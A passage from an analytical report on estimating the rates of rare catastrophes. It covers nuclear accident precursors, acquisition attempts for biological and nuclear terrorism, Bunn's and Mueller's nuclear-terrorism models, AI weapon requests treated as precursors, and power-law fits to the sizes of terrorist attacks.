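The correct average is q, so for small q the method nearly doubles the rate. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, also show that the sum of the probabilities overestimates the rate of core damage. The sum of 1.94 for a period with one accident appears to reflect this doubling, but one accident is too few to be sure. The remedy is to score the accident, too, by how likely it was beforehand. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, point out that the valve at Three Mile Island might have closed, so a score of 1 is too high.

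The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report warns that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred, because Three Mile Island was the only actual case of core damage. After the reviews, the analysts lowered the range slightly, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035. Minogue considered the core-damage rate the least reliable number the programme produced. The further an event lies along the chain from what anyone has observed, the more its estimated rate depends on extrapolation.

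### How later experience compared

The estimates fell sharply after 1979.

| Estimate | Basis | Severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1969–1979 (Minarick and Kukielka) | Precursors | 1.7 to 4.5 |
| US, 1969–1979 (Basin and colleagues) | One accident in 432 reactor-years | 2.3 |
| Average of risk studies of US plants (Minogue) | Engineering models | 0.3 |
| US, 1980–1981 (Sattison) | Precursors | 0.16 |
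| US, from 1980 (Wheatley and colleagues) | Precursors | 0.06 |
| Worldwide (Wheatley and colleagues) | Five accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 0.33 |

American reactors ran for 3,440 reactor-years between 1980 and the study by Wheatley and colleagues without another core-damage accident. If accidents had continued at even the low end of the revised range for the 1970s, 1.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number would have been four or five, and the chance of having none would have been about 1%. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the fall in the rate to the modifications and lessons that followed Three Mile Island, but the record is also consistent with an estimate for the 1970s that was too high.

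Operating experience also cannot confirm the low recent estimate of 0.06 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of no accident in 3,440 reactor-years is 81%, and at five times that rate it is still 36%. By the rule of three, the accident-free record rules out only rates above about 0.9 per 1,000 reactor-years. The precursor estimate is about fifteen times lower, and that difference comes entirely from the engineers' escalation probabilities.

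The number of precursors is a poor guide to the risk. Analysts found 58 in 1980 and 1981, more per year than in the 1970s, but the events were less dangerous. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Sattison warns against reading trends from the programme's successive reports, since the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its rules for selecting events.

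### Why harmless precursors cancel out

The National Academy of Engineering committee argues that analysing precursors can reduce uncertainty about how likely an accident is, because precursors are much more common than accidents. Whether the analysis does so depends on the source of the escalation probabilities.

Suppose an analyst of terrorism has k precursors in T years and no attacks, and has no other information about how precursors escalate. The rate of precursors is about k/T. None of the k precursors escalated, so the rule of three, with precursors in place of years, limits the escalation probability to about 3/k. The upper bound on the attack rate is then

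(k/T) × (3/k) = 3/T

The number of precursors cancels out, so the bound is the same as for an analyst who knew only that T years had passed without an attack. More precursors mean more opportunities for an attack, but also more occasions on which an attack did not follow, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The National Academy of Engineering committee makes the same point when it calls a harmless precursor ambiguous, because such an event is evidence of both danger and safety.

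If precursors arrive as a Poisson process with rate μ and each escalates to an attack independently with probability q, then attacks and harmless precursors are independent Poisson processes with rates μq and μ(1 − q). Counting harmless precursors therefore helps estimate μ(1 − q), but it provides no information about μq unless something else connects the two rates, such as outside knowledge of q.

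The table gives bounds and estimates for 50 years without an attack. The last two columns are posterior means that use the same Jeffreys prior on the rate of precursors but different priors on the escalation probability. A Beta(1, 99) prior represents outside evidence equivalent to 100 earlier precursors, one of which escalated.

| Harmless precursors | Upper bound on escalation probability | Upper bound on attacks per year | Mean attacks per year, Jeffreys prior | Mean attacks per year, Beta(1, 99) prior |
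|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.06 | 0.0098 | 0.0034 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

With the Jeffreys prior, multiplying the number of precursors by 100 barely changes the estimate, which matches the 0.01 that the same prior gives when applied directly to the attack rate. With the outside evidence, increasing the precursors from 20 to 200 raises the estimate fourfold. By 2,000, the harmless precursors outweigh the outside evidence, and the estimate approaches 0.02, the value that a uniform prior on the attack rate gives with no precursors.

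The space shuttle program shows how people can misread harmless precursors. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with suitable photographs, and engineers came to regard the strikes as an acceptable risk. In 2003 a strike destroyed *Columbia*. From the 65 harmless strikes, an analyst could have put an upper bound of 3/65, or 4.6%, on the chance that a strike would destroy the shuttle. Multiplying by the share of missions with a strike gives 3/79, or 3.8% per mission. The same bound follows from 79 safe missions without any data on foam. It allows for a loss every 26 flights, which is too high to be reassuring. The useful information came from outside the flight record. Ten years before the accident, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had modelled how foam could damage the heat shield and concluded that the danger deserved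 attention.

Reactor engineers have outside information of this kind because they can test pumps and generators as often as they like. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* notes that a safety system's chance of failing in an accident will generally differ from its chance of failing in normal operation, although the two are almost certainly correlated. The tests are therefore informative only to the extent that the analyst can say how strong the correlation is. For a terrorist plot, the corresponding evidence would be practice trials, plots with other weapons or expert judgement, and each of these resembles the real event less than a pump test resembles a reactor accident.

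Taking the escalation probability from outside information also makes the estimate sensitive to missing precursors. The estimated attack rate is then proportional to k, so if half the precursors go unrecorded, the estimate will be half what it should be. The bound of 3/T would not change, because k cancels out. The NRC largely avoids the problem of missing precursors, since American law requires operators to report safety failures and the agency keeps inspectors at every plant. Voluntary reporting is less dependable. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, says that a change in the number of reports to American aviation's reporting system for pilots is not a reliable sign of a change in safety. With attacks, the people planning them also try to prevent any precursors from being reported.

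### How adding stages lowers the estimate

Analysts often divide the path from precursor to attack into stages and estimate the chance of passing each one. The National Academy of Engineering committee recommends this approach, citing the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who argues that it improves judgements when uncertainty is high, partly because errors in different parts may offset each other. This is reasonable when there is evidence about each part, but when there is none, the errors all go in the same direction.

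The Jeffreys and uniform priors for a probability both have a mean of one half, so each additional stage without data halves the estimate. In the example of 20 harmless precursors in 50 years, treating the whole path as a single stage gives the 0.0098 attacks per year in the table above. If all 20 stopped at the first stage and the analyst adds further stages that nobody has ever reached, the estimate falls as follows.

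| Stages in the model | Attacks per year | Average gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 100 years |
| 2 | 0.0049 | 200 years |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 400 years |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 1,600 years |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 52,000 years |

The only difference between the first row and the last is that the analyst divided the model into more stages. A ten-stage model looks more rigorous than a one-stage model, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell that most of the reassurance comes from the number of stages.

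The solution is to choose the prior for the whole path first and then divide it among the stages. If the analyst's prior chance of completing the path is one half, three equally difficult stages should each have a prior mean of 0.79, and ten should each have 0.93. Beta priors can be divided exactly, because a Beta(a, b) probability multiplied by an independent Beta(a + b, c) probability has a Beta(a, b + c) distribution. For two stages, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), splits into Beta(0.5, 0.25) for the first and Beta(0.75, 0.25) for the second. With these priors, the two-stage estimate is 0.0074 instead of 0.0049. The remaining reduction from 0.0098 is justified, because learning that all 20 plots failed at the first stage, with another still ahead, is stronger evidence of a low chance of completion than learning only that none became an attack.

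### Dependence between stages

Multiplying stage probabilities causes another underestimate when the same people face every stage. Suppose 90% of plotters are incompetent and have a 1% chance of passing any stage, while 10% are capable and have a 50% chance. On average, 5.9% of plotters would pass a given stage. An analyst who assumes the stages are independent calculates the chance of passing two as 5.9% of 5.9%, or 0.35%. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the capable minority. With three stages, the independent calculation gives 0.02%, while the true figure is 1.25%, about 60 times as high.

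A hard stage changes who is left. Capable plotters are 10% of those who begin but 85% of those who pass the first stage, so the chance of passing the second is 43%, not 5.9%. For two equally difficult stages, the average chance of passing both is

(average chance of passing one)² + variance of that chance between plotters

Treating the steps as independent ignores the variance in ability among actors. This is a serious problem for rare attacks, because only a few unusually capable people or groups are likely to get far, and an average over everyone who ever showed an interest is a poor estimate of their chances. A laboratory trial with recruited novices measures such an average, so its pass rate may be too low for people who have already overcome other obstacles.

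The same problem occurs in reactors when one cause disables several safety systems. The Browns Ferry fire burned through shared cables. In 2011, one earthquake and tsunami damaged three reactor cores at Fukushima, which account for three of the five accidents in the worldwide count. Minogue thought the engineering models of the time disagreed with the precursor estimates partly because they could not represent correlated failures. Positively correlated failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and an analyst with enough precursors can check for this. Bier and Yi (1995) treat this as a statistical problem in its own right in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*.

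For plots, the best protection against dependence between stages is to estimate each stage's pass rate only from the groups that reached it. If 200 groups began, 12 passed the first stage and five of those passed the second, the second stage's pass rate is 5/12, which already reflects the greater capability of groups that pass the first stage. But very few groups reach the later stages, so data are scarcest where dependence matters most. Dependence can also lower the pass rates of later stages, because a group that gets further has given the police more time to notice its plot. This may make later stages harder than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to skill.

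### When the precursor is itself an attempt

These problems all concern the step from precursors to attacks, which an analyst who wants the attempt rate can sometimes skip. If the recorded precursors were sustained, real-world efforts to carry out the attack in question, they are attempts by definition, and k/T estimates the attempt rate without an escalation probability. Twenty attempts in 50 years give a rate of 0.4 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.62, if the record is complete and the attempts were independent.

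The attack rate stays as uncertain as before, with the same upper bound of 0.06. But for some questions the attempt rate is enough. If an AI system raised each attempt's chance of success by ten percentage points, 0.4 attempts a year would mean 0.04 additional attacks a year, whatever the original chance of success.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If only five of the 20 events were sustained efforts and the others were threats, enquiries or idle plans, the attempt rate is 0.1 a year and the AI system adds 0.01 attacks a year. The analyst could keep all 20 and multiply by the share of such events that turn into attempts, but that share is another escalation probability that needs its own evidence. Efforts to acquire a weapon are particularly hard to classify, because the people involved may have wanted to use it, sell it or threaten someone with it, and the record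 often does not show which.

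## What acquisition attempts show about biological and nuclear terrorism

The fullest public record of efforts to acquire biological or nuclear weapons is START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. Righetti, drawing on it, reports that terrorists made 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon and succeeded in 263 of them (45%). They succeeded in 26 of 130 attempts to obtain biological agents (20%), and individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 (21%). START's descriptions of the database cast doubt on both the attempt rate and the chance of success that these figures imply.

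### What the database counts

START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* and Binder both give a total of 593 events over 35 years. Righetti's total of 581 is so close that it probably includes every event in a slightly earlier edition of the suite, and not all of those events were attempts to obtain something. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, START's category for plots ranges from a group discussing the possibility of seeking or using an agent to failed acquisitions, so some of the 581 events may have been only discussions.

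Righetti's count of successful acquisitions is probably too low. Righetti counts 263, 26 of them biological, while Binder counts 284 cases of use or attempted use, 28 of them with biological agents. Acquisitions should outnumber uses, because an attacker normally has to obtain an agent before using it, and START also lists people who obtained one and never used it. Righetti's figures are most likely counts of use from the earlier edition. If so, Righetti's failures include people who did obtain an agent, and 20% understates the chance of acquiring one. Checking this would take the full database, which START provides on request, because its public *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* shows only some of the variables.

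Failures missing from the database have the opposite effect. Righetti expects such databases to over-represent successes, because successes are easier to observe. Suppose START has found all 26 successes with biological agents but only half of the failures. The true number of failures is then 208 instead of 104, which lowers the chance of success from 20% to 11% and raises the attempt rate from 3.7 a year to 6.7. The rate of successful acquisitions stays at 0.74 a year.

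Righetti also cites an older count by the bioterrorism researcher W. Seth Carus, who found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon. In eight of those cases (57%), they acquired one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from START's 20%, since the 95% confidence intervals, about 33% to 79% for Carus's cases and 14% to 28% for START's, do not overlap. The two lists probably differ in what they include, and a list that leaves out more failures will show a higher success rate.

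START's database also leaves out incidents with criminal or purely personal motives, which START keeps in other databases. This is reasonable for a study of terrorism, but an estimate of catastrophic attempts should include those by people who want to kill thousands over a private grievance.

The annual rate varies more than 200-fold depending on which count an analyst uses. The rates in the table assume that Righetti's biological events cover the same 35 years as START's total.

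| What the analyst counts | Cases | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN events of every kind (START) | 593 | 35 | 17 |
| Events with biological agents (Righetti) | 130 | 35 | 3.7 |
| Individuals seeking biological agents (Righetti) | 48 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Instances of people pursuing biological agents (Righetti) | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Terrorists interested in a biological weapon (Carus) | 14 | 100 | 0.14 |
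| Science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent (Righetti) | 2 | 30 | 0.07 |

Righetti attributes both the 48 and the 13 to START's database but does not explain why the first is almost four times the second. A stricter reading of "pursuing" would account for the difference.

The sources agree much more closely about attacks that took place. *Breaking taboos* (2023), a study of why insurgents seek CBRN weapons, finds 433 incidents with such weapons among the 181,691 in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2017, which is 0.24% of the total and about nine a year. Binder's 284 cases come to about eight a year, although the two databases cover different periods and have different rules. Most of the disagreement is therefore about events that stopped short of use, which an attempt rate depends on.

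### Which events were attempts at a catastrophe

Very few of the 130 biological events can have been attempts at the 10,000-death attack, which requires a sustained effort to release an agent that spreads from person to person. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards non-contagious weapons. Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest candidate in the database's period, since R.I.S.E. was active earlier, in the 1970s. If Aum made the only such attempt between 1990 and 2024, the rate is 0.029 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0007 to 0.16. Counting all 130 events as attempts would give a rate 130 times as high.

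The two science graduates in the last row of the table come from a set of cases that Rose Hadshar compiled for Righetti's report. Righetti's test is whether the person would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if able to, so someone can count without ever having tried to obtain a contagious agent. Some of the experts Righetti cites apply this test to Aum and also to Ted Kaczynski, an American whose mail bombings would not appear in any list of biological attempts.

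Which count to use depends on the question. To estimate how often people have attempted this attack in the past, an analyst should count only the people who tried. To estimate how many would attempt it if AI made it much easier, people with the motive but not the means are also relevant, although identifying them takes a good deal of guesswork. Even if the judgement about both graduates is right, two cases in 30 years are compatible with any rate from 0.008 to 0.24 a year, a thirtyfold range from chance alone.

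### The ricin comparison

Cases that never become public can make as large a difference. Ricin is a plant toxin, so it cannot cause an epidemic, but it appears repeatedly in American criminal cases. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts Righetti spoke to felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above 10 a year, more than 30 times the public rate.

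Chance cannot explain the gap. Eight incidents in about 24 years fit a rate of between 0.14 and 0.66 a year, far below the experts' 10. One possible reason is that police forces do not publish everything they find. According to an FBI report quoted by Righetti, state and local forces have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped. The experts may also have been counting something broader, because a person can intend to use ricin without ever making a sustained effort. If only a third of those 10 people a year made a sustained effort, the attempt rate would be 3.3, still ten times the public figure.

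The experts are anonymous and Righetti gives no data behind their figure of 10 a year, so it is weak evidence about ricin. It is even weaker evidence about epidemic weapons, because police might notice a larger project more easily, or its organisers might hide it more carefully. But nothing in the public record rules out a factor of 30, and applying that factor to Aum's single attempt would raise the rate from 0.029 a year to 0.86.

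More hidden attempts do not imply more attacks. Suppose two countries each have one successful attack every 30 years, but the first has 0.33 attempts a year and the second has 10. If an AI system doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, both countries get one additional attack every 30 years. If it instead adds ten percentage points to that chance, the first country still gets one additional attack every 30 years, but the second gets one additional attack every year. The thirtyfold uncertainty about attempt rates therefore makes the estimated harm from AI uncertain by the same factor when an analyst states uplift in percentage points. It has no effect when the analyst states uplift as a ratio and applies it to a known attack rate.

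### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Nuclear terrorism has even fewer cases, and two well-known estimates of its likelihood differ widely. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) starts from acquisition attempts. Its numerical example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt each year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes.

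| Route to a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share multiplied by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. (One line of the article gives the 5% in the last row as 0.5 instead of 0.05, but the result is correct.) Bunn assumes a 40% chance of turning what the group has obtained into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt succeeds. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

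Bunn calls these values one plausible set and invites readers to replace them. Bunn bases the attempt rate partly on a count of three to six known acquisition attempts in the previous fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and raises it to 0.6 to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year chance to between 11% and 21%. Bunn also thinks there may have been no capable group with nuclear ambitions before the late 1980s, in which case the earlier decades are not useful for estimating the rate.

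### Mueller's barriers

The political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer. He put the likelihood at about one in three billion in a 2008 conference paper, according to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017). His argument relies on a long list of barriers. A University of Ottawa paper by Kwok describes a sequence of 20 steps, taken from the work of Michael Levi, and failure at any step ends the plot. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, the overall chance would be 1 in 3.5 billion, which is in line with Mueller's estimate.

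A Cato Institute chapter makes the same case in prose. Plotters would have to corrupt insiders who might betray them, escape an international search, recruit skilled people without anyone noticing their absence, and keep the project secret for months or years. Its strongest point is that a single plot would have to succeed at all of these.

| | Bunn | Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.6 | – |
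| Number of stages | 3 | 20 |
| Average chance of passing a stage | 38% | about 33% |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5.6% | about 1 in 3 billion |

The third row gives the chance of success at each stage if all the stages in a model were equally hard. The two values are similar, so nearly all of the gap between the estimates comes from the number of stages. Three stages at Mueller's 33% would give 3.7%, close to Bunn's 5.6%. Twenty stages at Bunn's 38% would give about 1 in 220 million. To get 5.6% from 20 stages, each stage would need an 87% chance of success.

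This is an extreme case of an estimate falling as the analyst adds stages. One chance in three is far too low for most of 20 steps taken in order, because the groups that reach the later steps are unusually capable and might be able to retry a step or find another route. Bunn could still be wrong, because a plot involves more than three difficulties and no actual cases support the 40% chance of making a working bomb.

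Multiplying the chances of overcoming each barrier gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. To get an annual figure, an analyst must then multiply that by the number of attempts per year. Bunn's estimate of the chance per attempt is about 170 million times Mueller's, too large a gap for any disagreement about the number of attempts to explain.

The historical record hardly helps to choose between them. At 3.4% a year, the chance of no nuclear terrorist attack in the 20 years since Bunn's article is 50%. Under Mueller's figure it is almost 100%, so those 20 years favour Mueller's figure by only two to one. The lack of attacks is somewhat stronger evidence against a 2004 forecast by Graham Allison of Harvard that an attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. At 50% per decade, the United States would have had a 22% chance of reaching 2026 without an attack.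 (Downes and Hobbs treat Allison's forecast as an annual probability, but the sentence that the Cato Institute chapter quotes is about a decade.)

### Disputed attempts and seized material

Even the short list of known nuclear attempts is disputed. An effort to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993, in which sellers supposedly cheated Osama bin Laden's aides, is often cited as evidence of al-Qaeda's ambitions. The Cato Institute chapter traces the story to a defector who had stolen $110,000 from the organisation. Two other people, including the man who supposedly made the purchase, said it never happened. The chapter also reports that a computer recovered from al-Qaeda showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo apparently spent $30 million on its nerve gas programme alone.

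If Aum's efforts were the only real attempt in the fifteen-year period Bunn uses, the attempt rate would be 0.067 a year and the ten-year chance of an attack would fall from 29% to 4%. Bunn's higher rate includes an allowance for undetected attempts, while Mueller's side doubts some of the reported ones. The public evidence is not enough to determine which correction should be larger.

Stolen nuclear material is another possible precursor. Bunn cites 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that governments had confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by 2005, and says they had declined to confirm others. Reporting is voluntary, as Downes and Hobbs point out, so a change in the total may only mean that governments have become more or less willing to report.

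None of the known cases appears to have involved a real buyer. The rule of three would put an upper bound of about 3/18, or 17%, on the share with a terrorist buyer if the 18 seizures were a fair sample, but they probably are not. The Cato Institute chapter says that police caught nearly all the known thieves trying to sell, and Bunn suggests that competent thieves who already have buyers may go uncaught.

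A seizure also shows only that someone had material to sell, whereas an attempt rate concerns the people who want a bomb. Most of the thieves had no customer, and a terrorist group could spend years looking for a seller without any material changing hands. Bunn mentions a Russian trial in 2003 over an offer of $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. The client may or may not have been a terrorist, but such an offer is closer to an attempt than most seizures are, and a count of seized material would leave it out.

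### What estimates of nuclear terrorism can support

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can give a meaningful probability for nuclear terrorism, because the available data are too far removed from the event. They class it as a "virtual risk", alongside an invasion by hostile aliens. They also object to treating terrorists like reactor components. Terrorists, unlike pumps, adapt to new security measures, so a model should calculate their choices instead of taking them as inputs.

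That objection applies to the attempt rate. Bunn recognises that a group is more likely to try when success looks more likely. In one of the article's examples, better security halves the chance of theft and cuts the chance of a black-market purchase by 40%, and Bunn assumes that groups then make 20% fewer attempts. Together, these changes reduce the ten-year chance of an attack from 29% to 14%. Without the drop in attempts, it would fall to 17%. However, the 20% is a guess, and the calculation does not predict how groups would react.

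There are records of groups that wanted nuclear weapons and of people who stole nuclear material, so the comparison with aliens goes too far. A committee convened at the request of the US Congress reached a more moderate conclusion in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism and noted that analysts often have only expert judgement. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear" but was more positive about narrower questions, such as how much one security measure would reduce the risk compared with another.

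Bunn's security example supports this distinction. With 0.2 attempts a year instead of 0.6, the same measures would cut the ten-year chance from 11% to 5%. The risk falls by about half at either rate, so an official choosing between two security measures may not need to know the attempt rate, but one deciding how much to spend needs to know both the attempt rate and the chance of success. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, which makes the measures worth about $600 billion a decade at 0.6 attempts a year and $240 billion at 0.2. With Mueller's chance of success, they would be worth about $4,000.

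Nelson and Nelson (2011), in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons*, write that security analysts often avoid estimating the probability of an attack by setting it to one. They consider this adequate for comparing defences at a single site, but not for dividing a budget between sites with different chances of being attacked, or for judging deterrence. Uplift trials make the same assumption, so they can show which of two AI systems helps an attacker more, but not how much harm either would cause.

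### Requests to AI systems as precursors

AI companies can observe a new kind of precursor when a user asks for help with a weapon. Righetti notes that some followers of extremist ideologies have already experimented with AI. A company that detects such a request can ban the account or report the user to the police. Estimating an attempt rate from the number of bans or reports also requires knowing how many of the users were serious, how many would have acted, and whether the company applied the same detection rule throughout.

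Intent is hard to establish because sincere requests are rare. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom want to kill large numbers of people. Its filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, such as students, novelists and people testing the system. The company would ban about 10,090 accounts, and fewer than 1% of them would belong to someone dangerous. Using the number of bans to estimate the number of would-be attackers would give a figure about a hundred times too high.

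The total also depends on the filter. With the same 100 people asking, bans would fall to about 5,090 if engineers halved the rate of false alarms, and rise to about 20,090 if they made the filter more cautious and doubled that rate. A growing user base, or one person opening several accounts, would also raise the total. As with the police records from Andhra Pradesh, a change in data collection can make a shrinking threat look like a growing one, and software companies can change their filters much more often than researchers revise a database.

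A user can sincerely request help with an attack without ever making a sustained effort to carry one out. The 100 dangerous users represent one attempt if one in 100 of them would go on to make a real attempt, but only 0.1 if one in 1,000 would. Banning them makes this fraction harder to estimate, because the company can no longer see whether they give up or continue with another company's model. Without outside evidence about how often such users go further, harmless requests cancel out of the attack rate, as other harmless precursors do.

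Companies could make their counts much more useful by following up a random sample. If investigators examined 300 of the 10,090 banned accounts and found no one with a serious intention, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1% on the dangerous share, or about 100 accounts. Publishing the number of active users would give the exposure needed to calculate a rate. Running an old version of the filter alongside each new one would show whether bans rose because users' behavior changed or because the filter did. The police would still have to report how many of the people referred to them had done anything beyond asking, which is the most valuable figure.

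## Extrapolating from the sizes of ordinary terrorist attacks

An analyst can use the sizes of ordinary attacks to estimate what fraction of attacks would kill at least 10,000 people. Terrorists have carried out thousands of deadly attacks, most of which killed a few people and some of which killed hundreds. The analyst fits a curve to the number of deaths per attack and extends it past the largest attack on record to estimate the chance of a larger one.

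### The power law

Deaths per attack have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that very large values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. The usual model is the power law. Above some minimum size xmin, the probability that an attack kills at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/xmin)^−(α−1)

The parameter α sets how quickly large attacks become rare. With α = 2.4, a tenfold increase in size makes an attack about 25 times rarer. The model assumes that this ratio holds both between 10 and 100 deaths, where there are plenty of data, and between 1,000 and 10,000, where there are almost none.

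The best-known application is by Clauset and Woodard. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, ask how likely an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 was, given all the others. They use a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people, and count 2,749 deaths in New York. In their simplest calculation, xmin is 10 and α is 2.4, so the chance that one of the 994 attacks reaches that size is

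(2,749/10)^−1.4 = 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600

The expected number among 994 attacks is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or 32%.

The estimate depends on fitting the curve only to attacks with 10 or more deaths. If the same power law started at one death, the estimate would be 18%. That power law would also underestimate the share of deadly attacks that kill 10 or more people, giving 4.0% when the true share is 7.5%.

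### An 11–35% chance over 40 years

In the full analysis, Clauset and Woodard first removed the 2001 attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. To allow for uncertainty about the curve, they tried a power law and two distributions whose tails eventually fall faster. The data were not enough to distinguish between the three. They fitted each model to 10,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the real attacks with repeats allowed, and averaged the results.

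| Model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, xmin estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, xmin = 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, xmin = 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, xmin = 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

These results correspond to 0.003 to 0.011 attacks per year, or one every 94 to 340 years. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier, which would have required a probability below about 1%.

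They call this conclusion highly robust, and it is, but the probability itself varies with the data and method. Fitting the power law to the Global Terrorism Database instead of their main source gives 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results gives 56%. Explosives account for the largest share, at 37%, while chemical and biological weapons together have a 2.3% chance of producing such an attack, with an interval from 0% to 8.5%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate is 3% if xmin is chosen automatically and 22% if the analyst sets it at 10.

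### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an equally large attack between 2012 and 2021. They put the 2001 attack back into the data and considered three scenarios for the number of deadly attacks per year.

| Model | 400 a year ("optimistic") | 2,000 a year ("status quo") | 10,000 a year ("pessimistic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
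| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in those ten years is known to have killed as many people as the 2001 attack, although terrorism was probably more frequent than in the middle scenario. START counted 10,900 attacks in 2017, 28% more than in 2012. The University of Maryland (2020) reported about 17,000 for 2014 and nearly 8,500 for 2019. These totals include attacks that killed nobody. In the same database, 39% of attacks up to 2007 were deadly. If that share held in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2019, those years averaged about 4,400 deadly attacks each.

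Scaling the forecasts to 4,400 attacks a year gives a 74% chance of a 2001-sized attack during the decade with the power law and 37% with the log-normal. The chance of no such attack was 26% with the power law and 63% with the log-normal. None happened, which favours the log-normal by only 2.4 to 1. A decade is too short to show which curve is right, even when the forecasts differ this much.

### Objections to the fit

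The journal published six comments on the paper, five of which criticized its statistical assumptions. Reich and Porter (2013) did the most damage to the headline figure. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but adds a parameter that lets the tail bend. They also raised the minimum attack size from 10 deaths to 50 and then 100. The last column of the table extends the fitted curves to 10,000 deaths.

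| Model and minimum size | Attacks used | At least 2,749 deaths, over 40 years | At least 10,000 deaths, over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, 10 | 994 | 32% | 6% |
| Generalized Pareto, 10 | 853 | 9% | 1% |
| Generalized Pareto, 50 | 102 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Generalized Pareto, 100 | 33 | about 0% | 0% |

The last fit implies a maximum possible death toll of roughly 3,300, so under that model an attack that kills 10,000 people is impossible. Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most heavy rain but tropical storms produce the extremes. Little can be learned about tropical storms from data on thunderstorms, and Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks in the record are comparable to the one in 2001.

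The power law fits the middle of the range well. With α = 2.4, it predicts about 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths, and Reich and Porter count 102. It predicts 39 with more than 100 deaths, and they count 33. But it also predicts about four attacks with at least 500 deaths, while the largest in the data, excluding the 2001 attack, killed approximately 500. Mohler (2013) found a similar shortfall for bombings. Replacing the single power law with two, joined at 80 deaths, cut the estimated chance of a 2001-sized bombing from 37% to about 4%. Only 43 bombings killed more than 80 people, and Mohler accepts that this may be too few to estimate the tail.

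Schoenberg (2013) suggested a "tapered" power law, which earthquake researchers use because its tail eventually falls off exponentially. He thought the 2001 attack might be an outlier under this model after all. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

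In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these models with a proposed mechanism for producing large attacks. They also warned that raising the minimum size discards data, so a flexible model may fit noise. This is a fair criticism of the fit to 33 attacks, whose 90% interval for the shape of the tail ranges from a fixed maximum to a moderately heavy tail. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power law's results depend much less on the minimum size, though a stable estimate can still be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape.

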